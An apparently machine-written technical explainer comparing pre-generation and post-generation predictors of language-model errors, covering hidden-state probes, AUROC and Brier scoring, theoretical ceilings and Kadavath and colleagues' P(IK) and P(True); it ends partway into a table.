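# Predicting a language model's errors before and after it answers: how much accuracy is lost by not waiting

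## What the two kinds of error predictor see and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It answers questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so a reader often cannot spot an error from the wording alone. Researchers therefore build error predictors, which estimate how likely a given model is to answer a given question correctly. A pre-generation predictor reads only the question, before the model has written anything. A mid-generation predictor also reads the part of the answer written so far. A post-generation predictor reads the question and the finished answer, or several answers to the same question.

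Predicting an error before the model answers takes little compute and can stop a wrong answer before anyone sees it. A prediction made after the answer can use more information and is usually more accurate. The difference in accuracy depends on the task and, more than it should, on how researchers set up the comparison.

### One question on its way through a model

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector for that token, called the hidden state. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

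A hidden state depends on its own token and on everything before it, never on what comes after. The state at the last token of the prompt therefore has the whole question behind it and none of the answer. This is where a pre-generation predictor reads. (In a chat model the very last tokens are usually markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried several of these positions and kept the one that worked best in cross-validation.)

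The model uses that same state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the question has one fixed answer. Under sampling, it picks a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. One run may then answer Hartford and another New Haven. With either method, the model takes the chosen token as input, computes hidden states for it, and repeats the cycle until it produces an end marker.

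| Point on the line | Text so far | Predictor that reads here |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | What is the capital of Connecticut? | Pre-generation |
| Partway through the answer | … The capital of Connecticut is | Mid-generation |
| End of the answer | … The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city. | Post-generation |

A post-generation predictor can use the state at the last token, the average state over all answer tokens, or the state at the exact answer token, "Hartford". Changing that token would make the answer incorrect.

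Some predictors don't use hidden states. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, before or after it answers, or sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ (semantic entropy). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) named two widely used estimates. P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, judged from the question alone, and P(True) is the probability that the model gives to a proposed answer being true. Outsiders have little else for closed commercial models, because the companies do not expose hidden states. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) could therefore test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on the confidence they stated in words. Most of the evidence on hidden states comes from open models of modest size.

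### Training a probe

Error predictors are usually linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models about 60,000 trivia questions each. They saved the hidden state at the last prompt token, let the model answer at temperature zero (greedy decoding), and graded each answer right or wrong against the reference. They set aside 10,000 questions to choose the best layer for the probe. They split the rest into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated so that each part was the test set once.

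The fitting takes one line of arithmetic. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be the average state over questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average over those it got wrong, and $\mu$ the midpoint between them. The probe is the direction $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, and the score of a new question with state $h$ is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

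A high score means the state lies on the "right" side. Training on only 2,560 graded questions matched the result from the full training set.

This score ranks questions but is not a probability. To get one, Kale and many others fit a logistic probe, $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are chosen to match the grades. Some groups replace the linear rule with a small neural network. Any of these methods can produce a post-generation predictor by using states from the end of the answer, with no other changes.

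### Scoring six answers

Suppose a model answers three of six questions correctly, and two predictors each estimate the probability that it answers each question correctly (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Grade | Pre-generation | Post-generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | right | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | wrong | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| E | wrong | 0.3 | 0.2 |
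| F | wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The AUROC is the chance that a random correct case gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. A tie counts as half, as in the formula that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes out:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_+ = s_-).$$

Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the pre-generation column, A ranks above all three wrong answers, B ranks above two of them, and C ranks below D, ties with E and ranks above F. Counting the tie as half, that gives 6.5 out of 9, or 0.72. In the post-generation column, only C and D are in the wrong order, which gives 8 out of 9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

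The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The pre-generation predictor's differences are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 1.28, and dividing by six gives 0.213. The post-generation predictor scores 0.118, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

The Brier score can change when the AUROC does not. Halving every number in the pre-generation column preserves the ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.72, but the Brier score worsens to 0.278. The Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. If a model fails nine questions in ten, a predictor that always outputs 0.1 gets an excellent Brier score of 0.09, even though its AUROC of 0.5 shows that it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem on programming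 tasks, where small models almost always failed and a low Brier score was therefore easy to get. Many studies report expected calibration error instead of the Brier score. They sort the predictions into bins, often ten, and average the distance between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers in each bin.

### One question, thirty answers

So far we have assumed that the model answers each question once. Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question at temperature 1. In one of their examples, the model gets 20 of the 30 right, so it is unclear how to label the question.

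Suppose a model answers the same question 30 times and gets it right 20 times. A question-level label gives the question a single value, which is either the share of right answers, about 0.67, or a yes-or-no label based on whether that share passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this question counts as one the model can answer. An answer-level label applies to a single answer, so the same question yields 20 cases marked right and 10 marked wrong.

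A pre-generation predictor can give this question only one score. If that score is 0.67, it matches the question-level label perfectly. Against the answer-level labels, all 200 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so the AUROC within this question is 0.5. Over a whole dataset its AUROC will still be higher, because easy questions contribute more of the right answers. A post-generation predictor reads each answer and may be able to separate the 20 right answers from the 10 wrong ones. Two studies with the same model, questions and probes can therefore find very different advantages to waiting, only because one labelled questions and the other labelled answers. Under greedy decoding each question has just one answer, so the two kinds of label are the same.

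A high share of correct answers is also only weak evidence of knowledge when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit an example to Owain Evans, an AI researcher. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks an integer in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four.

### The gap, and what a fair comparison needs

The gap is the post-generation score minus the pre-generation score for the same model, questions and labels. In the six-answer example, the gap is 0.17 in AUROC and −0.095 in Brier score. Both are improvements, because lower Brier scores are better.

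The accuracy gap between the two predictors measures the value of seeing the answer only if researchers use the same model, questions, labels, decoding, and training data for both, and choose the layer and token with equal care. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Error predictors are scored against labels of which answers are correct, and those labels can be unreliable. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which models had to write conclusions. Keyword overlap marked 15.7% of the conclusions correct, while two independent language-model judges marked 5.5% correct. Different predictors did best under the judges' labels. Keyword marking depends partly on an answer's surface wording, so a predictor with access to that wording can score well without detecting any errors. This probably inflates the scores of post-generation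 predictors most. Scores also depend on how refusals are treated. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, while Orgad and colleagues dropped refusals from the data. Questions that drew an "I don't know" got some of the lowest scores from the question-only probe, so they are easy cases, and keeping them in the data likely helps the early predictor.

The decoding method can change a pre-generation predictor's score by as much as many of the reported gaps between predicting before and after the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained question-only probes on maths problems to predict whether either the greedy answer or the majority vote of five samples would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 for the greedy answer and 0.76 for the vote. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.68 and 0.85, a difference in the opposite direction, so no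 constant correction would work for both models.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, scored an early and a late predictor on the same responses to five sets of maths problems. The AUROC was 0.785 for the early predictor and 0.884 for the late one. But the early predictor was trained on question-level success rates, while the late one's training target also used each answer's own grade. The two predictors also used hidden states from different stages of the model's training. Ni, Bi and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the response, so the 0.10 difference is best read as a rough figure. Kale's comparison is closer to a matched test because it used greedy decoding and the same training and test splits for both probes. On factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.696 for the early probe to 0.756 for the late one.

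Training data can also leak if sampled answers to one question land in both the training and the test set, because a probe can then score well by recognising the question. Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore split training and validation data by question, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) held out whole families of problems built from the same template.

The remaining choices are which layer and which token the probe reads. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) varied only the token position, keeping the same small network, 2,000 training questions and middle layer. It measured how often the probe's yes-or-no prediction matched the outcome. For Qwen2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, the probe scored 69.3% when it read only the question, 70.0% when it read the last answer token and 72.6% when it averaged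 over the answer. The gap was therefore either 0.7 or 3.2 points, depending on a choice that many papers make with little comment. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why the last token can give weaker results, which is that models often repeat themselves or drift towards the end of an answer. It found a stronger signal at the end of the first sentence.

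The same group found that the best layer varies with the dataset and the model, so using one layer for both predictors may favour one of them. Each predictor's layer should be chosen separately, on questions kept out of the test set. Choosing it on the test set can inflate the result. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, moving the choice of layer to validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. The inflation may be smaller for language models, since *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau over the upper-middle layers, where a neighbouring layer does about as well as the best.

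### Why predict early, and what waiting costs

A system that predicts an error can decline to answer, look something up, use a tool, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. Most of these options are more useful before the first model answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues used question-only probes to send each problem to one of several models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Ni and colleagues (2025) also warn that a check run after the answer does not prevent the model from producing false text, which can mislead whoever sees it.

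Most of the extra time and computation needed for a late estimate goes into writing the answer. Ni and colleagues (2026) timed early and late estimates for Qwen3-8B on eight problems from each of five maths sets. The early estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds and the late one took 58 to 230 seconds, roughly 1,500 to 5,300 times as long. Kale reports that a late estimate requires only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much inference as an early one, across nine datasets that include short trivia. The two papers use different measures, which explains part of the gap between their ratios, and answer length probably explains much of the rest.

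Neither figure applies when the system will write the answer anyway. The late predictor of Ni and colleagues (2026) needs about 0.2 milliseconds per response once the hidden states exist. Waiting takes much extra time or computation only when an early warning would have stopped the answer or sent the question elsewhere.

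## Theory: the best score a question-only predictor can reach

A pre-generation predictor can score lower than a post-generation one for two reasons. Under sampling, the question alone doesn't determine whether the answer will be right, so the predictor lacks information that no better probe can supply. This puts a hard limit on its score, and a short calculation gives the limit. Under greedy decoding, the question does determine the outcome, but predicting it takes computation that the model hasn't done yet. This sets no hard limit, so the loss in score is harder to work out in advance.

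### The lowest possible Brier score

Let $p(q)$ be the chance that a sampled answer to question $q$ is correct, and let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A pre-generation predictor gives the same number $f(q)$ to every answer to that question. Its expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(q)-Y)^2 \mid q] = (f(q)-p(q))^2 + p(q)(1-p(q)).$$

The squared difference between $f(q)$ and $p(q)$ is the predictor's own error, and it is zero when $f(q)=p(q)$. The term $p(q)(1-p(q))$ does not depend on the predictor. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model gets the question right half the time, and close to zero when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The lowest Brier score any question-only predictor can reach is the mean of this term over all questions, $\mathbb{E}[p(q)(1-p(q))]$.

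Now let the predictor read the answer $a$ as well, and write $r(q,a)$ for the probability that the answer is correct given both. The same argument puts its floor at $\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]$. Over the possible answers to one question, $r$ averages out to $p(q)$, so the difference between the two floors simplifies:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] - \mathbb{E}[r(1-r)] = \mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2].$$

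The expected gain from an ideal reading of the answer is therefore the mean squared change it makes in the estimate. If a reader can grade every answer with certainty, $r$ is always 0 or 1 and the gain equals the whole floor. A reader who picks up only a hint gains less, but the identity still holds with $r$ as the probability given the question and that hint.

### How many questions are in doubt

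Suppose a third of the questions have $p=0.9$, a third 0.5 and a third 0.1. The Brier floor is $(0.09+0.25+0.09)/3$, or about 0.143.

For the AUROC, ten answers to one question of each kind give 15 right answers (9, 5 and 1) and 15 wrong ones (1, 5 and 9), which make 225 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The best question-only predictor ranks the questions by $p$. Each of the nine right answers to the easy question then ranks above 14 wrong answers and ties with one, for 14.5 points. Each of the five right answers to the middle question ranks above nine and ties with five, for 11.5. The single right answer to the hard question only ties with nine, for 4.5. The total is 192.5 out of 225, so the highest AUROC a question-only predictor can reach is about 0.856.

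The general rule comes from statistics. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, proved that no ranking beats the one that orders cases by their true probability. Their formulas give the ceiling

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p(q)-p(q')|}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are two questions drawn independently and $\bar p$ is the model's average accuracy. The ceiling rises with the typical difference in $p$ between two questions. In all four cases below, the model is right half the time overall.

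| Chance that a sampled answer is correct | Brier floor | Best question-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Thirds at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.856 |
| Halves at 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

An AUROC of 0.83 could thus be the best possible score on one set of questions and a mediocre one on another. Medical statisticians know this problem from disease risk scores. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) simulated 100,000 patients whose outcomes occurred with exactly the probabilities given by their risk scores. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell-shaped distribution, 0.83 when they were evenly spread, and 0.93 when they were concentrated near 0 and 1. Squeezing the bell-shaped distribution into half its range, around the same centre, lowered the AUROC to 0.58, although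 every score still matched the patient's true risk.

van Dalen goes on to say that a tool which scores above such a ceiling must be less accurate about individual risk. That holds only if the tool has nothing more to go on than the original risk score. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* calls the idea of a general trade-off between good ranking and accurate probabilities a misconception. A post-generation predictor shows why: it can pass the question-only ceiling and still give accurate probabilities, because it has read something new.

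Even partial information from the answer can improve predictions when the question leaves correctness uncertain. In the example with thirds, suppose a late predictor can sort the answers to the middle questions into a better half, right 80% of the time, and a worse half, right 20% of the time, but learns nothing from the other answers. Its estimate moves by 0.3 on a third of the questions, so the Brier score improves by $0.3^2/3 = 0.03$, and the best AUROC rises from 0.856 to 0.889. If the questions were instead split between success probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, even a flawless grader could improve either measure by only 0.02.

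The ceiling applies only to answer-level labels, not when the label is $p(q)$ itself. But the share of correct answers among a few samples is a noisy estimate of $p(q)$. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew five samples per question for GPT-OSS-20B and fifty for smaller models. For a question with $p=0.5$, the share has a standard deviation of 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with fifty, so the success-rate scores of these models aren't directly comparable.

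The same noise distorts estimates of the ceiling. Suppose every question in a dataset has $p=0.5$, so the true ceiling is 0.5. With five samples per question, some questions will look easy and others hard by chance, and putting the observed shares into the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.75. With fifty samples, it still gives 0.58. The Brier floor is easier to correct. Its naive estimate is too low by a factor of $1-1/N$ for $N$ samples, so multiplying by $N/(N-1)$ corrects it.

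### Training on error rates instead of single answers

The best question-only predictor outputs $p(q)$, so it seems natural to train a probe on an estimate of $p(q)$ rather than on a single right-or-wrong grade. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) did this in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, using ten sampled answers per question. They trained the probe on a "soft target", the share of the ten answers that are wrong, which estimates the model's risk of error on that question, $1-p(q)$.

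They prove that this share is the best unbiased estimator of the true risk. If the samples are independent, each answer has the same probability of being wrong, which is the true risk, so the share equals the risk on average. The grades carry information about the risk only through the total number of wrong answers, and the share is the only function of that total that is right on average for every possible risk. By the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem, the share therefore has a lower variance than any other unbiased estimator.

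The proof assumes independent samples at one fixed temperature, answers that are plainly right or wrong, and a grader without systematic errors. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled at temperature 1 and caution that the estimate may not hold for a model used at another temperature. Their automatic grader occasionally made mistakes. The theorem is a textbook fact about proportions. It doesn't show that a probe trained on the share will predict better, which has to be tested by experiment.

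The usual alternative is to label a question by its greedy answer, but that label can be a poor estimate of risk. Suppose the most probable answer is correct and has a probability of 0.3, while the other 0.7 is spread over many wrong answers. The greedy label would be "no error", even though 70% of sampled answers would be wrong. Labeling the question by a single sampled answer gives an unbiased but noisier estimate.

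A second theorem in the same paper bounds how much this noise harms training. With $m$ questions and $N$ samples each, the noise term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{mN}$, and the rest of the bound depends only on $m$. So if graded questions are plentiful and the total number of answers is fixed, the bound is lower when more questions are asked once each than when fewer are asked ten times each. Repeated sampling makes most sense when graded questions are scarce.

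The experiments used five models of at most about nine billion parameters and three sets of questions, each with a source passage in the prompt. Instead of reading only the last prompt token, the probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states $h_j$ of all prompt tokens,

$$\hat h=\sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{u^\top h_j}}{\sum_k e^{u^\top h_k}},$$

and feeds it to a logistic classifier. Training adjusts the vector $u$, so the probe can give most weight to the tokens that help it most. This is called attention probing. The late probe works in the same way but uses only the tokens of the answer. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC scores were as follows.

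| Questions | Early probe, greedy labels | Early probe, soft targets | Late probe, greedy labels | Late probe, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answers found in a passage) | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts) | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.705 | 0.715 |

Soft targets raised the early probe's score by 0.027 on average. They helped the late probe less, so the gap between the two narrowed on all three datasets. On SQuAD, for example, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043. The early probe improved in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, its scores with and without soft targets were identical to the last printed digit. Separately trained probes would rarely match that closely, so those entries may be copies.

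The weighted average mattered more than the soft targets. With greedy labels for both, a linear probe on the plain average of the prompt's hidden states scored 0.086 lower than the attention probe. Some of that gap may come from the choice of layer, since the linear probe used the last layer and middle layers often worked best.

It is less clear why soft targets help. The test scores measure how well a probe predicts a yes-or-no error label. If that label is for the greedy answer, as the set-up suggests, greedy training labels are not biased for the test. Soft targets would then have to help by providing a finer training signal, which separates a question the model misses six times in ten from one it always misses.

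The gain from soft targets is also inconsistent. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam set, soft targets cut the early probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. The proof covers multiple-choice answers too, so the problem is probably in how the probe was trained. In a separate test on HotpotQA, scores rose steadily as the number of samples increased from three to ten. But the ten-sample probe for Llama-2-7B scored 0.591 in that test and 0.655 in the main results, a larger difference than the average gain from soft targets.

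### When the question fixes the answer

Under greedy decoding, $p(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so the Brier floor falls to zero and the AUROC ceiling rises to 1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that randomness in the label rules out a perfect classifier only at temperatures above zero. Their question-only probes, tested at temperature zero, still reached only 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia, so something other than randomness limited their scores.

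Majority voting gives less noisy labels than single samples but noisier ones than greedy decoding. In the earlier example, the model's chance of answering correctly was 0.9 for a third of the questions, 0.5 for another third and 0.1 for the rest. If the model has only one possible wrong answer to each question, the majority of five samples is right with probability 0.991, 0.5 and 0.009 respectively, and the best question-only AUROC rises from 0.856 for single samples to 0.937. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy answers are easier to predict than votes because their labels are less noisy. Their scores support this for only one of the three models they compared, so the noise ceiling can't have been the main constraint on the other two.

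An imperfect score under greedy decoding is unlikely to mean that the hidden state has lost part of the question. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. For any two prompts, the states coincide only on a measure-zero set of parameter values. Random initialisation almost surely misses that set, and gradient descent doesn't move the model into it. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover models with weights rounded to low precision. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two prompts with the same state.

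The last hidden state therefore identifies the question, and under greedy decoding the question determines both the answer and whether it is right. In the classical sense, then, the hidden state already contains all the information needed to predict correctness. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a representation computed from a sentence cannot hold more information about a label than the sentence itself. The greedy answer is likewise computed from the question, so in this sense it adds no information. Yet late probes tend to score higher under greedy decoding, as in Kale's comparison on factual questions.

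To resolve the puzzle, one has to count only the information that a particular reader can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. They write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ for the lowest average log loss (a penalty for putting low probability on what happens) that any member of $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it reads $X$. The usable information is the improvement over reading nothing:

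$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

Computation can increase this quantity, although it cannot increase information in the classical sense. In their example, the ciphertext and public key of an encrypted message together determine the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can predict almost none of it from them. Decryption makes the message usable without adding classical information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other deterministic processes. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, but its output looks random to an observer who has limited computing time and doesn't know the seed.

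Writing an answer is similar to decryption in that the state at the end of the question fixes what the model will write, but may do so in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this case: a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can hold much information about it, little of it usable. A question-only predictor with unlimited computing power could run the model on the question and check the result, but it would then effectively be a post-generation predictor. How much a simple early probe can read depends on how much of the answer the model has computed by the end of the question, which is probably a good deal for a recalled fact and much less for an answer that it computes step by step.

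### Why reading more can still hurt

An ideal predictor never loses by reading more, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. Xu and colleagues build this option into their definition, and it guarantees that usable information is never negative. A trained probe has no such guarantee. If the early probe outputs $f$ and the late probe outputs $g$, the measured improvement in the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{early}}-\text{Brier}_{\text{late}}=\mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f-p)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(g-r)^2].$$

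Only $\mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2]$ measures the value of seeing the answer. The other two terms are the errors of the two probes. In the example where a weak reading of the answer reduced the squared error by 0.03, a late probe that is typically off by 0.2 adds 0.04 in squared error, so it does worse than a perfect early probe. Pimentel and colleagues found the same problem in estimates of mutual information, where the estimated gain from a richer input can be negative even though the true gain never is. Under greedy decoding with an ideal reader as the standard, $r$ and $p$ are equal, so the whole measured gap is the difference between the two probes' errors.

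Limited training data is one source of such errors. Xu and colleagues show that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and is larger for more flexible predictors. A late probe that takes in more tokens, or uses a larger network to combine them, may therefore need more graded questions before the extra input improves its predictions.

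A badly chosen token can do similar damage. A probe at a late token reads a different vector from the early probe's, not the same vector with information added, and facts about the question may be harder to find in it. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AUROC of probes for final correctness falls early in the answer, and suggests that the question's influence fades as the text gets further from the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report a clear reversal for Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, where the early probe with soft targets scored 0.815 and the late probe, which read only the answer's tokens, scored 0.773.

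A late probe that also receives the early probe's score as an input would avoid most of this. With enough training data, it should do no worse than the early probe, because it could learn to use that score alone.

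## Trained heads and self-evaluation: P(IK) and P(True)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic built an early and a late predictor for the same language models. They trained the early one, P(IK), on graded questions, and got the late one, P(True), by asking the model about its own answer. The models had between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters, and most lacked the further training that makes a chat assistant, so the exact scores are out of date. Both methods are still in use, and P(True) is a common baseline for probes.

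### P(IK): a score for the question alone

P(IK) comes from an extra output, called a value head, which turns the model's hidden state into a probability. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues made one training example from each of the thirty answers they had sampled per question. A question with 20 right answers entered the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". If the head outputs $f$ for this question, its total log loss is

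$$-20\log f-10\log(1-f),$$

which is lowest at $f=2/3$. The thirty yes-or-no labels therefore work like one soft label.

Fine-tuning adjusted the whole model along with the head, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. The head can produce a score at any token, but the researchers trained and tested it only at the last token of the question. They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage. This showed no major advantage in early experiments, so they kept the head.

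One version of the 52-billion-parameter model was trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The other was trained on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a story) and writing Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the test, a question counted as known if more than half of the model's thirty answers to it were right.

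| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained head ranked questions well but gave poor probabilities, and training on arithmetic largely fixed the probabilities. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained head gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get. The GSM8K result improved even though neither version of the head had trained on such problems, but the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores look better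 than they should because the model failed most of the problems. An early predictor can score badly because it has never trained on the task, and its poor score is then weak evidence of how much seeing the answer would have helped.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard a question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but were trained on different text. On 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On 826 questions that only B got right, the averages were 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was only about 0.06 higher on the questions that it alone got right, so most of the signal probably reflects general difficulty.

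In a second test, they trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. Model B predicted B's successes better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well.

### What happens when the prompt contains a hint

P(IK) also rises when the prompt includes helpful text, although it was trained only on bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Across TriviaQA, shorter articles raised P(IK) more than longer ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

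For GSM8K, the researchers added varying amounts of a worked solution after the problem. P(IK) generally rose as they included more of the solution, and rose more consistently in the version trained on four tasks. The head received a question and part of a solution, as a mid-generation predictor does, except that the model had not written the solution itself.

They then tested wrong hints, made by sampling the model's own reasoning and keeping only attempts that ended in a wrong answer. These hints produced lower scores than good hints but still raised P(IK) somewhat, while hints taken from a different problem lowered it. The head therefore distinguished relevant solutions from irrelevant ones more reliably than right solutions from wrong ones.

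### P(True): asking about a finished answer

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "(A) True" rather than "(B) False" when it is shown a question and a proposed answer. The proposed answer is one of the model's own samples, which makes the task harder because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 0.5 when the prompt didn't include twenty worked examples from the same task. On arithmetic, the largest model gave almost every answer, right or wrong, a P(True) above 0.5, although right answers still tended to score higher. Adding the examples mainly improved calibration and did little to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

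The ranking improved when the prompt listed five sampled answers for the model to compare before judging one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model must then judge whether James Monroe is correct. Jefferson appears twice, which counts against Monroe.

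Comparison samples helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, where answers are short, but less on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Kadavath and colleagues did not test why. A likely reason is that short answers often match word for word, so the samples show which answer the model gives most often, while two correct programs can look different. Their separate analysis of answer entropy supports this explanation, because it found that larger models often wrote several different correct programs for the same problem.

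Calibration is still a problem for P(True) in more recent open models. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages. Average calibration error ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 across their three question sets. Changing only the language of the judging instruction shifted the error by up to 0.04.

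### Why these scores do not give the gap

Subtracting the P(IK) scores from the P(True) scores would not measure how much seeing the answer helps, mainly because P(IK) had question-level labels and P(True) had answer-level ones. Kadavath and colleagues also show the AUROCs for P(True) only in a plot, without exact values.

If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, for example, the best question-only predictor gets an AUROC of 0.833 when the label is whether a single answer is correct, but 1 when the label is whether the chance of success is above one half. P(IK) was also fine-tuned, while P(True) relied on a prompt. Both differences favour P(IK), the early predictor, so subtracting the scores would probably understate the gap. A fairer test would fine-tune a second head that also takes the answer as input, and score both heads on the same answers.

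### Stated confidence before and after answering

Asking a model to state its confidence before and after it answers comes closer to a fair comparison, because both estimates can use the same questions, answers and grades, and neither needs training. Kale did this with seven models on factual questions, logic puzzles and maths problems. Each model read the question and gave a percentage confidence without solving it, answered at temperature zero, and then gave a second percentage for its answer. The table shows the AUROC of both estimates.

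| Model | Factual | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
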